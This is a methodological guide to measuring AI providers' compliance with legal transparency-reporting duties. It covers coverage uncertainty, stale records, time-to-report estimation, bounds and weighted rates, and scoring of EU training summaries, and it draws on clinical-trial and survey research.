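| Report found | The law covers or may cover the model, and a verified report applies to it | A training summary that names the model |
| None found, coverage established | The coverage probability is at least 0.95, and the full search finds nothing | A chatbot on sale in the EU with a published compute figure of 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| None found, coverage uncertain | The coverage probability is between 0.05 and 0.95, and the full search finds nothing | A model that may or may not have passed 10^26 FLOP |
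| Not covered | The coverage probability is 0.05 or less, whether or not there is a report | A model that only transcribes speech |

The cutoffs of 0.95 and 0.05 are a matter of judgement, but the measurer should choose them before searching. Ideally, the person who estimates coverage shouldn't know whether the search found a report, because they may be tempted to assume that a respectable company with no report must be exempt.

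The measurer should keep the coverage probability next to the code, especially for reports it found, since some of them may be voluntary. Recording what the provider said also helps. Das and colleagues separate blank answers in the federal inventories from explicit negatives, "not applicable", "unknown" and information withheld for legal or security reasons. Similarly, a provider that denies being covered gives the measurer a claim to check, unlike one that ignores the email.

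The federal study shows how much difference the codes make. Of the 78 parent agencies, 17 had a report, if the housing department's statement counts as one. The other 61 had published nothing, but only 8 of them can be called non-compliant, because outside evidence showed that they used AI. It was uncertain whether the remaining 53 had anything to report.

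## Keeping records current and measuring lateness

These codes are reliable only for the day the measurer assigned them. A model with no report may get one the following week, and a model that was too small in March may pass a threshold in June. A stale record is an entry that was right when someone made it but no longer describes the model, the report or the law.

| What is out of date | Example | Effect on the compliance rate |
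|---|---|---|
| The candidate list | It lacks models released since someone compiled it | Too high if newer models have fewer reports |
| The report | The provider trained the model further after publishing | Too high, because an outdated report counts as a current one |
| The model's status | The provider withdrew or renamed it, or it became covered | Either direction |
| The rule | Legislators changed a threshold or a deadline | Either direction |

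### Old lists

Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP appears on an undated page, and readers could easily mistake it for a current figure. On another page, Epoch AI says it had identified over 30 such models as of June 2025, so the count was about 16 months old in October 2026.

The true number has probably grown a lot since then. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

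Suppose a list contains 33 models, and 26 of them (79%) have a required report. Developers then release 32 more models, and 16 of those have a report. The current rate is 42 of 65, or 65%, but someone using the old list would still get 79%. If a larger share of the newer models than of the older ones had reports, the old list would understate compliance.

The remedy is to recount from a fresh download of Epoch's database, which should be much more current than the headline figure.

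Other parts of the page are also out of date. Epoch AI still relies on "current discussions" about whether the EU would count fine-tuned versions separately, although the Commission's guidelines addressed this question in July 2025.

### Old reports

The European Commission says that when a provider trains its model further, the six-monthly update to its EU training summary should be dated and appear alongside the modified model.

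The explanatory notice doesn't say when the six months begin. If a provider publishes a summary in January and trains the model further in May, the update might be due in July or in November. Outsiders often can't see when a provider has trained a model further, so an old date on a summary is weak evidence of a breach. But the template includes a question about whether the provider continuously trains the model on new data. If a provider answers yes and its summary is a year old, the measurer has good reason to ask about it.

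Two fields in the template help measure lateness. One is for the date of the last update, and the other is for the summary's version, with links to earlier versions. If a model launched in March and its summary was last updated in September, the first version might have appeared on launch day or six months late. The measurer has to follow the links or look in a web archive to find out.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its risk framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A 14-month-old framework may still comply, because the developer may have reviewed it and found nothing to change. Deploying a substantially modified model requires a new transparency report, so the measurer should look for a second document instead of an update to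 the first.

It's best to record separately whether a report exists and whether it is current. If eight of ten models have a summary but two of those summaries leave out later training they should cover, the publication rate is 80% and the rate for current summaries is 60%.

### Old and contradictory statuses

If a provider renames a model, a measurer may count it twice, once with a report and once without. With ten models and eight reports, one duplicate would lower the measured compliance rate from 80% to 73% (8 of 11). Missing a newly covered model usually raises the rate, because its provider may not have reported yet.

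If a provider withdraws a model that never had a summary, the model is no longer counted in the denominator for models currently on the market. It should stay in the denominator for models launched since August 2025, because the summary was due at launch. Otherwise a provider could improve its record by withdrawing the models it failed to report.

Research on clinical trials shows how much trouble bad status data can cause. EU rules require the sponsor of a drug trial (the organisation responsible for it) to post results on a public register within 12 months of the trial's completion, though most early-stage trials are exempt. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) downloaded the whole register in January 2018 and identified 7,274 trials whose results were definitely due. Of these, 3,601 (49.5%) had results.

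The register listed 11,531 trials as completed or terminated in every country, but 3,392 of these (29%) had no completion date, so nobody could tell whether the 12-month deadline for reporting results had passed. Only 22% of the otherwise eligible trials without a date had results. If all of them had been due, the overall reporting rate would have been about 41%.

The register has a separate entry for each country in which a trial takes place, and these entries were often inconsistent. They listed 5,754 trials as finished in some countries but not in others. Goldacre and colleagues excluded these trials because some might still have been running. But 84% had a date for the end of the whole trial, which should be available only once the trial has finished in every country, and 63% had results. Excluding them may therefore have made compliance look worse than it was.

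If every trial in both groups had been due, the reporting rate would have been 49%, almost the same as the published figure. The figures are close only because the two errors nearly cancel out, and people measuring compliance for AI models can't rely on that.

These figures are old. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* reports that the share of EU trials with published results has since risen, mainly because of a few countries.

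### Old rules

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. Experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission hadn't committed to a change.

Raising the compute threshold could remove most models from the rule's coverage. Epoch AI gives a numerical compute estimate for 25 of its 33 models, and 23 of those estimates are below 10^26 FLOP. If the EU raised the threshold to 10^26, a measurer who kept using the old one would keep looking for reports on models that probably no longer needed them. Applying the new threshold to earlier years would hide failures to report that occurred while the old one applied. The measurer should therefore keep every version of the rule, with the dates on which it started and stopped applying.

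News about deadlines can also mislead. Someone who knows only that the AI Omnibus delayed parts of the AI Act might wrongly excuse a missing training summary.

### A routine for rechecking

Each fact in the dataset needs two dates, the date it became true and the date someone last checked it. If a provider publishes a summary in July and a measurer finds it on 1 October, recording only the October date would make the provider look up to three months later than it was. Compute estimates and coverage probabilities need dates too, because new evidence can change them.

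The measurer should save a dated copy of the dataset at every check instead of overwriting the previous one. These copies let the measurer calculate past rates and tell whether a change came from providers' behaviour or from corrections to the data. Saved copies of the reports can also reveal edits that a provider made without changing the report's date.

Monthly checks seem reasonable for AI models. Goldacre and colleagues built a public website that updated its figures on EU trials every month, including the status of each trial. An extra check also makes sense whenever a rule changes, and in January for American duties that depend on the previous year's revenue.

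Each check should include the models that already have reports. Suppose 30 of 50 models have reports, and over the next six months providers publish five more and take down three. The correct rate is then 32 of 50, or 64%. A measurer who rechecked only the 20 models without reports would find the five new reports but miss the three removals, and would calculate 35 of 50, or 70%. If every check were done this way, the measured rate could never fall.

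Finally, the published rate should come with the age of the data behind it. For example:

> The records include models released up to 15 September 2026. Reports were checked between 28 September and 1 October 2026, and compute estimates were last reviewed in August 2026. The law is given as in force on 1 October 2026.

### Why a snapshot penalises recent releases

Even an up-to-date dataset can mislead readers about late reporting. Suppose providers launch ten models at the start of every month and always publish the summary 60 days late. At the end of the sixth month, 40 of the 60 models have summaries, or 67%. At the end of the twelfth month, 100 of the 120 do, or 83%. Providers are as late as before, but compliance appears to have improved because the models from the latest two months make up a smaller share of the total.

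This also makes comparisons between providers unfair. A company that launched most of its models last month has had less time to publish late reports than one that launched most of them a year ago.

One solution is to choose a fixed period, such as 120 days, and count how many of the models launched at least that long ago had a report by day 120. This is easy to explain, but it ignores the newest models, which may be the ones people most want to know about.

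### Estimating the time to report

The Kaplan-Meier method also uses data from the newer models. Medical researchers often use it to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. Here, the event is the publication of a report instead of a death.

Suppose there are ten covered models. Five have reports, published 0, 0, 30, 60 and 120 days after launch. The other five still have no report 20, 45, 90, 200 and 300 days after launch, so the crude reporting rate is 50%.

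For each day when a report appears, the method includes only models that had no report before that day and that the measurer has observed for at least that long. It calculates the share of these models that remain unreported, then multiplies the daily shares together.

| Days since launch | Models still being followed without a report | Reports published | Estimated share still unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
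| 0 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 80% |
| 30 | 7 | 1 | 80% × 6/7 = 69% |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 69% × 4/5 = 55% |
| 120 | 3 | 1 | 55% × 2/3 = 37% |

The model launched 20 days ago counts in the first row but not the second, because nobody yet knows whether it will have a report by day 30. In the last row, an estimated 37% of models remain unreported, so an estimated 63% have a report by day 120.

Dropping the three unreported models that are less than 120 days old gives 5 of 7, or 71%, which could be too high because recent models with reports still count.

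An estimated 63% of models get a report within 120 days, but a report published in that time can still be late. If reports were due at launch, as EU training summaries are, only two of the ten models complied on time. That 20% needs no correction for recent releases, because every model has already reached its deadline.

#### What the estimate assumes

The main assumption is that newer models will get reports at the same pace as older ones did. In the example, the estimate for day 120 depends partly on what happened to older models between days 90 and 120. The assumption could easily be wrong for EU summaries, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. If providers now publish faster, a curve based partly on older models will understate how many of the newest ones have a report by day 120. With enough data, the measurer could draw separate curves for models launched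 before and after the AI Office gained those powers.

If a provider withdraws a model to avoid publishing a summary, it's safer to keep following the model as unreported. Ending observation at the withdrawal would mean assuming that the model was as likely to get a report as any other.

The method also assumes that all ten models are covered, that the searches found every report, and that the launch and publication dates are right. If a report was missing on 1 June and present on 1 July, monthly checks show only that it appeared between those dates, though the date on the document may narrow this down.

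With only ten models, a single report can also change the result substantially. The last row of the table depends on three models, and if the one that reported on day 120 hadn't done so, the estimate would be 45% instead of 63%. Reports from one provider tend to appear together, so ten models from three companies provide less information than ten models from ten companies would.

#### Time to report in American clinical trials

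*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used the method on a much larger scale. A US law requires certain trials to submit results to the ClinicalTrials.gov registry within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. Regulations that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covered, and the first results under these regulations were due in January 2018.

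The researchers downloaded the full registry at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019. The last download they analysed contained 316,342 trials. They removed 294,817 that the law didn't cover, 16,650 that weren't yet due and 666 with official permission to delay, which left 4,209. The trials that weren't yet due outnumbered these almost four to one, so including them would have made the compliance rate almost meaningless.

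Results were submitted on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials (40.9%), and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the median time from completion to submission was 424 days, which is 59 days past the deadline. Monthly snapshots showed that the on-time rate had stopped improving in July 2018.

The curves also show that companies were more likely than other sponsors to submit results as the deadline approached, but once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to remain unreported if a company had sponsored it. A single rate would have hidden this pattern. If AI providers behave the same way, a measurer could learn more by following up soon after launch than by waiting a year.

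If a trial's entry gave only the month of completion, DeVito and colleagues assumed the latest possible due date. If they couldn't tell whether a trial was due, they left it out. A measurer could similarly treat a model known only to have launched in March 2026 as having launched on 31 March. This makes some reports look less late than they were, but it avoids accusing a provider of missing a deadline that hadn't yet passed.

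Earlier studies reported lower figures than the 40.9%. A 2012 study found that 22% of trials had results a year after completion, and a 2015 study found that 13.4% had reported within 12 months. DeVito and colleagues explain that both studies included trials the law didn't cover, because the rules were still unclear and the registry lacked the necessary data fields. Comparing these figures with the 40.9% therefore can't show whether compliance improved unless someone first removes the trials that never had to report from the earlier samples.

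## Calculating a rate and its range

Outsiders often don't know which AI models never had to report, so they can't remove those models from the calculation. The compliance rate they get therefore depends on how they treat models that may or may not be covered.

Suppose a measurer has a candidate list of 100 models, has estimated each model's coverage probability from its training compute, and has searched for reports:

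| Group | Models | With a report | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly covered | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Coverage probability of 0.5 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Certainly not covered | 30 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The calculation excludes the last group, even if some of its models have reports. That leaves 70 models, of which 36 have a report. Dividing 36 by 70 gives 51%, but this is the compliance rate only if the law covers all 30 uncertain models.

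### The certain-only rate

The simplest alternative is to ignore the uncertain models:

> Certain-only rate = reports for certainly covered models ÷ certainly covered models = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

In real data, "certainly" means a coverage probability above a high cutoff, such as 0.95. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* similarly used an algorithm to pick out the brain cancer trials that US law was highly likely to cover.

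This rate is hard to dispute, but it may not apply to the other covered models. Outsiders can be certain that a model is covered mostly when its developer discloses a lot, and such developers are probably also more likely to publish reports. In the example, 75% of the models that are certain to be covered have a report, compared with 20% of the uncertain ones.

A lower cutoff doesn't solve the problem. If the measurer counted only models with a probability above 0.5, raising the 30 uncertain estimates from 0.49 to 0.51 would cut the rate from 75% to 51%.

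### The weighted rate

The weighted rate counts each model in proportion to its coverage probability:

> Weighted rate = sum of coverage probabilities of models with reports ÷ sum of coverage probabilities of all models

The 40 models that are certainly covered count as 1 each, and the 30 uncertain ones count as 0.5 each. The numerator is 30 + (6 × 0.5) = 33, the denominator is 40 + (30 × 0.5) = 55, and the rate is 33 ÷ 55 = 60%.

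*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) proposed this formula for lending. American car-loan companies cannot require applicants to state their race, so regulators checking for discrimination estimated it from surnames and addresses. One such analysis supported a $98 million fine. Analysts usually assigned a person to a racial group if the probability of belonging to it passed a cutoff, and dropped anyone who didn't pass the cutoff for any group. The paper showed that this method can exaggerate the gap between groups, and that the size of the error depends heavily on the cutoff.

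Survey researchers use a similar formula, because an unanswered phone number may not belong to anyone eligible for the survey. *Estimating the Eligibility Status of Cases with Unknown Eligibility* (Amaya, Marlar and English, 2025) gives the example of a store surveying customers who are new parents. If a customer doesn't respond, the store can check its records for recent diaper purchases to guess whether the customer is a new parent. The survey formula counts every completed interview in full, since only eligible people complete one. The weighted rate instead counts the six uncertain reports at half, because a report about an AI model may be voluntary.

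Amaya and colleagues also describe a shortcut for surveys with no information about individual cases, which is to assume that the unknown cases are eligible as often as the known ones. This would be a bad idea for AI models, because adding irrelevant models to the list would make providers look more compliant. In the example, 40 of the 70 models with a known status are covered (57%), and using 0.57 for the uncertain models gives a rate of 58.5%. If the measurer had listed another 270 models that were obviously too small, only 40 of 340 would be covered (12%), and the rate would rise to 70.5%.

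### Bounds

The economist Charles Manski has worked since the 1980s on what researchers can learn when their data don't determine a single answer. His approach, partial identification, is to report the full range of answers that fit the data and whatever assumptions the researcher can defend.

The basic case is a survey with missing answers. Suppose 80 of 100 randomly chosen people answer a yes-or-no question, and 60 of them say yes. The true figure for the 100 is between 60%, if the other 20 would all have said no, and 80%, if they would all have said yes. As Manski explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the width of the range equals the share of answers that are missing. Surveying more people doesn't narrow the range if the same share fail to answer.

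For AI models, the missing fact is whether the law covers a model and so whether it belongs in the denominator. Counting a model that has a report raises the rate, and counting one without a report lowers it. The rate is therefore lowest if the law covers all the uncertain models without reports and none of those with reports, and highest in the opposite case.

> Lowest rate = certain reports ÷ (certain models + uncertain models without reports) = 30 ÷ (40 + 24) = 47%
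>
> Highest rate = (certain reports + uncertain reports) ÷ (certain models + uncertain models with reports) = (30 + 6) ÷ (40 + 6) = 78%

The 51% from counting every uncertain model as covered isn't the minimum, because the six uncertain reports might all be voluntary.

These bounds require no assumptions about the 30 uncertain models, but they are valid only if the list is complete. If there could be ten more covered models that are unlisted and have no reports, the lowest rate is 30 ÷ (40 + 24 + 10) = 41%. The highest rate stays at 78%, because the ten models might not exist. If the measurer were sure they existed, the highest rate would fall to 36 ÷ 56 = 64%.

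Each unseen model that the measurer assumes exists lowers the bottom of the range a little further, and there is no natural limit to how many to assume. The measurer has to choose a number and justify it, perhaps using the overlap between lists.

#### Narrowing the bounds

Extra assumptions make the range narrower. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. The example shows what each assumption buys:

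| What the measurer assumes about the 30 uncertain models | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47–78% |
| The law covers between 10 and 20 of them | 50–72% |
| The law covers exactly 15 | 55–65% |
| The law covers exactly 15, and these are at least as likely to have reports as the other 15 | 60–65% |
| The law covers exactly 15, and these are exactly as likely to have reports as the other 15 | 60% |

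For instance, if the law covers exactly 15, the denominator is 55. Anywhere from none to all six of the uncertain reports may be for covered models, so the rate is between 30 ÷ 55 and 36 ÷ 55. The last row is the weighted rate.

Another option is to limit how far the uncertain models can differ from the certain ones, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a bounded-variation assumption. The reporting rate among the certain models is 75%. If the rate among covered models in the uncertain group is no higher than that, and at most 50 points lower, the overall rate is between 56% and 75%. The overall rate is lowest, at 36 ÷ 64, if the law covers 24 of the uncertain models, including all six with reports. The 50-point limit would need some justification, such as the reporting rate among similar models whose status later became known.

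### How the weighted rate can go wrong

First, the probabilities must be well calibrated, meaning that the law covers about half of the models assigned a probability of 0.5. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) notes that the weighted formula's advantage over a cutoff depends on this calibration. In the example, the rate is 68% if the law covers only 20% of the uncertain models and 54% if it covers 80%.

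Even with calibrated probabilities, the weighted rate is reliable only if covered and uncovered models with the same estimated probability of coverage are equally likely to have reports. Often they aren't, because a provider knows its own training compute and has more reason to file if it has passed the threshold, which makes filing itself evidence of coverage.

Suppose the law covers 15 of the uncertain models, as expected, and these include all six with reports. The true rate is then 36 ÷ 55, or about 65%, so the weighted rate is about 5.5 points too low. Chen and colleagues' formula for the error gives the same result. Of the 30 uncertain models, 20% are both covered and reported. If filing and coverage were unrelated, 50% × 20% = 10% would be both. The uncertain models make up 30% of the list, so the extra 10% of them equals 3% of the list. Dividing that by the 55% of the list that is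 covered gives an error of about 5.5 points.

The measurer can use the filings to update the probabilities. Suppose that in the uncertain group, covered models have a 30% chance of having a report and uncovered models have a 10% chance. With 15 of each, that makes 4.5 reports for covered models and 1.5 for uncovered ones, matching the total of six in the data. The coverage probability rises to 0.75 for a model with a report and falls to 0.44 for one without, and the rate becomes 34.5 ÷ 55, or 63%. But chances of 40% and 0%, or 20% and 20%, would also produce six reports, so the measurer can't tell from the data which pair is right.

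Any update has to change the probabilities both for models with reports and for models without them. If the measurer set the probability of being covered to 1 for the six models with reports and left the other 24 at 0.5, the expected number of covered models among the 30 would rise from 15 to 18 for no good reason.

Voluntary filing, whether out of caution or to build a reputation for openness, has the opposite effect. It can be common. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that nearly half of the studies with results on the main US trial registry didn't seem to be legally required to post them. If all six uncertain reports were voluntary and the law covered 15 of the other 24 models, the true rate would be 30 ÷ 55, or 55%.

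For AI models, I expect the first effect to be stronger near a threshold, because publishing a report is a burden and a covered company has an extra reason to do it. That would make 60% more likely to be too low than too high. This is only a guess, though, and a few large companies that publish reports for all their models could make the opposite true.

### Simulating shared errors

The measurer also needs to know how far the true compliance rate could be from the weighted rate. If coverage is like a separate coin toss for each of the 30 uncertain models, the number covered varies only a little, both among models with reports and among those without. The compliance rate is then between 56% and 65% about nine times in ten.

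But coverage isn't like separate coin tosses. If outsiders underestimate how much compute one provider uses, they will probably do so for all its models. Suppose the 30 uncertain models come from three providers with ten models and two reports each, and that each provider's models are either all covered or all not covered. If each provider has an even chance, there are four possible rates:

| Providers whose uncertain models are covered | Probability | Compliance rate |
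|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| One | 3/8 | 32 ÷ 50 = 64% |
| Two | 3/8 | 34 ÷ 60 = 57% |
| Three | 1/8 | 36 ÷ 70 = 51% |

Every model still has a coverage probability of 0.5, and the weighted rate is still 60%. But there is now a one in four chance that the true rate is either 51% or 75%, both outside the earlier range.

With real data, there are too many combinations to list, so the measurer can simulate them:

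1. For each provider, draw a random error that applies to all its compute estimates.
2. For each model, draw a second error of its own, and adjust the model's estimate by both.
3. Count the models whose adjusted compute is above the threshold as covered, and calculate the compliance rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, then report the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

The total error should match the uncertainty of the original estimate, so the measurer mainly has to decide how much of the error is shared. Suppose two models from one provider both have estimates exactly at the threshold. If the shared and individual errors have the same variance, learning that one model passed the threshold raises the probability that the other did from 1/2 to 2/3. Outsiders have little evidence about the right split between shared and individual error, so it makes sense to run the simulation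 with several splits.

A simulation can also include unseen models, or give covered models a higher chance of having reports. Its range is narrower than the bounds because it gives extreme combinations a low probability, and the range is only as reliable as the assumptions behind that probability.

If all 30 cases depend on the same disputed legal question, the rate can only be 51% or 75%, so the measurer doesn't need a simulation.

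### Why a confidence interval doesn't help

An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the certain-only rate measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. For 30 out of 40, the usual formula gives 62% to 88%, which shows how much the rate might vary if the 40 models were a random sample from a much larger population. The measurer checked all 40, so there is no sampling error. The uncertainty comes from the 30 models whose coverage is in doubt, and the interval ignores them.

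If every number in the example were ten times larger, with 300 reports for 400 certainly covered models and so on, the confidence interval would shrink to 71–79%, but the bounds would still be 47–78%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that sampling error and doubt about the denominator are fundamentally different problems. More data reduces sampling error, but only better data, such as disclosure of training compute, reduces doubt about the denominator.

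Confidence intervals do make sense if the measurer checked a random sample of the candidate list, as the researchers did with New York employers. There is then sampling error as well as doubt about coverage, and the measurer should widen the bounds at both ends to allow for the sampling error.

### One number or a range?

The best argument for publishing a headline number is that people will use one anyway. If a measurer publishes only "47% to 78%", a campaign group may quote the first figure and an industry group the second. A well-explained 60% might be more informative than either. Survey researchers mostly do publish a headline number. AAPOR's *Standards Definitions 10th edition* (2023), the guide from the main American association of pollsters, describes the response rate based on estimated eligibility as the most commonly reported.

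Bounds can also be too wide to use. Suppose 5 models are certainly covered, and 4 of them have reports. Another 40 models may be covered, and 4 of those have reports. The bounds on the compliance rate are then 10% and 89%. Real data for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP could easily look like this. The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in the 1950s but, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), abandoned them because they were often very conservative.

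Manski replies that the evidence sometimes supports only a wide range. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact figures that depend on assumptions nobody has justified. He thinks researchers are drawn to it because the public and the scientific community reward strong conclusions. One form is "dueling certitudes", where each side uses its own assumptions to get a precise answer that contradicts the other's. The 51% and 75% in this example could be used this way. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) argues that admitting uncertainty won't end such disagreements but should make the discussion more productive.

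A range may also be enough to make a decision. If a regulator plans to step in when compliance is below 90%, bounds of 47% to 78% are enough to justify doing so. If the cutoff is 60%, compliance could be above or below it, and a headline figure of 60% would mostly hide that uncertainty.

I think the measurer should normally publish the rate and its range in the same sentence, so that it's harder to quote the rate alone. The exception is when the coverage probabilities are little more than guesses. Under the US Census Bureau's *Appendix D3-A*, a survey may calculate an adjusted response rate only if it has a "defensible basis" for the share of unknown cases that are eligible. The same rule would work well here. A probability of 0.5 has a basis if it comes from a compute estimate near the threshold. If the measurer chose 0.5 because they had no idea, they should publish only the certain-only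 rate and the bounds.

### Comparing two dates or two groups

A measurer can sometimes tell that compliance has risen without knowing the exact rate. Suppose the measurer checks the same 100 models six months later. All the old reports are still there, and five more of the certainly covered models and six more of the uncertain ones now have reports. The new bounds are 35 ÷ (40 + 18) = 60% and (35 + 12) ÷ (40 + 12) = 90%. Compliance has risen even though these bounds overlap with the old ones of 47% to 78%, because at least five more covered models have reports than before, whichever of the uncertain models are covered.

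The rate can't have fallen if the law covers the same models on both dates, because the denominator stays the same and the numerator grows by at least five, whichever uncertain models are covered. The smallest possible rise is 5 ÷ (40 + 24), or 8 points, if the only uncertain models covered are the 24 with no new report. The largest is (5 + 6) ÷ (40 + 6), or 24 points, if the only ones covered are the six that gained a report.

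This works only if the measurer searches equally hard both times and leaves out models released in between. If any reports have disappeared, the measurer must subtract them before working out the smallest rise. The result also shows only that providers have caught up on older models, not that they now report new ones more promptly.

Comparing groups is harder because each group has different models whose coverage is uncertain. The comparison is safe when the groups' ranges don't overlap. If one group's rate is between 30% and 45% and another's is between 55% and 80%, the second group's rate is higher whichever models turn out to be covered.

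A comparison can also hold if the same share of models is missing from both groups. Suppose the measured rates are 60% for American providers and 40% for Chinese ones, and that for every four models the lists include in each group, they miss one that has no report. The true rates are then 48% and 32%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the American rate is still 1.5 times the Chinese rate. Equal coverage is doubtful in this case, though, because a measurer who reads only English-language sources will probably miss more Chinese models, and these may have fewer reports.

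Comparing groups by rates that count only the models certain to be covered can mislead. If one group discloses its compute and the other doesn't, the models known to be covered in the second group may be its few most open models.

### A minimum reporting standard

AAPOR considers the statement "the response rate is X" unacceptable unless the researcher says exactly which rate it is. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025) extends this to surveys of businesses, and asks researchers to provide a table of case outcomes on request. A published compliance rate for AI models should come with at least:

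- the duty, the unit and the date;
- the number of models with and without reports in each coverage group, so that readers can recalculate every rate;
- the certain-only rate and the bounds, each under its own name;
- the weighted rate, if there is a defensible basis for the probabilities, with an explanation of that basis and of any simulation;
- the share of possibly covered models whose coverage is uncertain (30 of 70, or 43%, in the example);
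- the number of unseen models allowed for, and how much they lower the bottom of the range.

The measurer should choose the cutoffs and the method for estimating probabilities in advance. AAPOR forbids researchers from choosing an eligibility estimate to boost the response rate. A compliance measurer could be tempted to raise or lower the compliance rate, depending on who is paying for the work.

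For the example, a short statement could read:

> On 1 October 2026, 30 of the 40 models certainly covered by this duty had a report (75%). Another 30 may be covered, and 6 of those had a report. The compliance rate for all listed models is between 47% and 78%, with a weighted estimate of 60% based on training compute. If we have missed ten covered models that have no reports, the rate could be as low as 41%.

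## Scoring what a report contains

In that statement, a model counts as having a report however little the document contains. In the repository for Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, Blankvoort and colleagues found a "data summary" that roughly followed the structure of the EU's template. The answer to a question about whether Microsoft had used public data was that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information, and the questions about user data were missing.

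### Existence, completeness and accuracy

Comparing a report with the official template largely shows whether it contains everything required, but checking whether it is true usually requires evidence from outside the report.

The simplest way to measure completeness is a checklist, which a report passes only if the provider has filled in every required field that applies. This stays close to the law, but it treats a vague sentence the same as a thorough answer, and one missing date fails an otherwise good report. A graded score gives credit for partial answers and more weight to important fields, but the measurer must choose a pass mark to turn scores into a compliance rate.

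A checklist and a percentage score can give different results for the same document. Mistral's summary for its Ministral 3 3B model has no list of crawled websites and no full list of large public datasets, according to *Ministral 3 3B* by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. The summary would fail a checklist that required either list. The Lab gave it 58% for transparency and 59% for usefulness, so it would pass if the pass mark were 50% and fail if it were 60%.

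### The 242-metric framework

The Lab's scores come from the framework that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz developed for EU training summaries. They reviewed earlier research on documentation quality and chose six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a summary's transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up its usefulness score.

They then divided the summary into eight sections. Seven follow the template, and the eighth covers the document as a whole, including how easy it is to find. They split the template's fields in each section into separate questions, which they call metrics. For example, the field for the provider's name and contact details became one metric for the name, another for the contact details, and others on whether each is specific enough. There are 242 metrics in total. The section on user data has the fewest, with 14,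 and the section on general information about the provider, the model and its data has the most, with 54.

Scoring works as follows:

1. An evaluator gives each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is insufficient or missing.
2. The evaluator multiplies the answer by the metric's weight, which ranges from 1 to 25. The list of crawled websites has the highest weight, while the format of a date has a weight of 1.
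3. Metrics that don't apply drop out. If a provider used no synthetic data, for instance, it loses nothing for not describing any.
4. The score is the number of points earned divided by the maximum for the metrics that do apply.
5. The percentage becomes a grade. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, an A+ needs 95%, an A 90%, a B+ 80%, a B 75%, a C+ 60%, a C 50%, a D+ 40% and a D 25%. Anything lower is an F.

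Two metrics measure the completeness of the summary as a whole. The first is whether it gives its own version number, which has a weight of 3, and the second is whether it gives the date of its last update, which has a weight of 1. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is labelled "v1.0", so it earns 1 × 3 = 3 points. It also gives the date of its last update, so it scores 4 out of 4, or 100%. Bria AI's summary for its Bria 3.2 model omits the version number and scored 1 out of 4, or 25%.

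The published percentages and weights imply that, in the same section, SmolLM3 earned 7.5 of 11 points for clarity, 5.5 of 8 for consistency and 3 of 6 for correctness. Adding the 4 points for completeness gives 20 of 29, a transparency score of 69% for the section.

### The first five summaries

By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found four documents that providers labelled as EU training summaries. They also scored the Phi-4 document, although they weren't sure that Microsoft meant it as one.

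| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

SpeakLeash lost points because it sent readers to outside papers for details of its public data. Hugging Face left out one field about synthetic data and put the information in the next field. The Phi-4 document scored 87% for the transparency of the document as a whole but 0% for its sections on scraped data and user data, so a well-presented document can still contain very little.

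A provider can score high without disclosing a lot. Bria AI says it trained its model only on licensed data, and the template calls for relatively little information about such data, so few of the demanding questions applied.

A scored summary may also not be legally required yet. AI Accountability Lab's *SmolLM3-3B* gives the model's publication date as 8 July 2025. If the model was on the EU market by then, it has the later deadline for older models, so its summary shouldn't count towards a compliance rate in 2026.

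### A transparency index for companies

The best-known scoring exercise in this field, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies instead of documents. Wan and colleagues wrote 100 indicators for the 2025 edition. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The index's advisory board and outside AI researchers reviewed the list.

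The researchers asked 23 major developers to submit reports on their practices. They scored 13 companies, each on its flagship model. For six of the 13, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves. They used AI agents to help with the search and reviewed everything the agents found. They also discussed the scores with companies, which could clarify their practices or disclose more.

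Each indicator is worth one point. The first covers how the developer acquires its training data. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that produces the index, gives Mistral 0 on this indicator because the company says it does not communicate about its training datasets.

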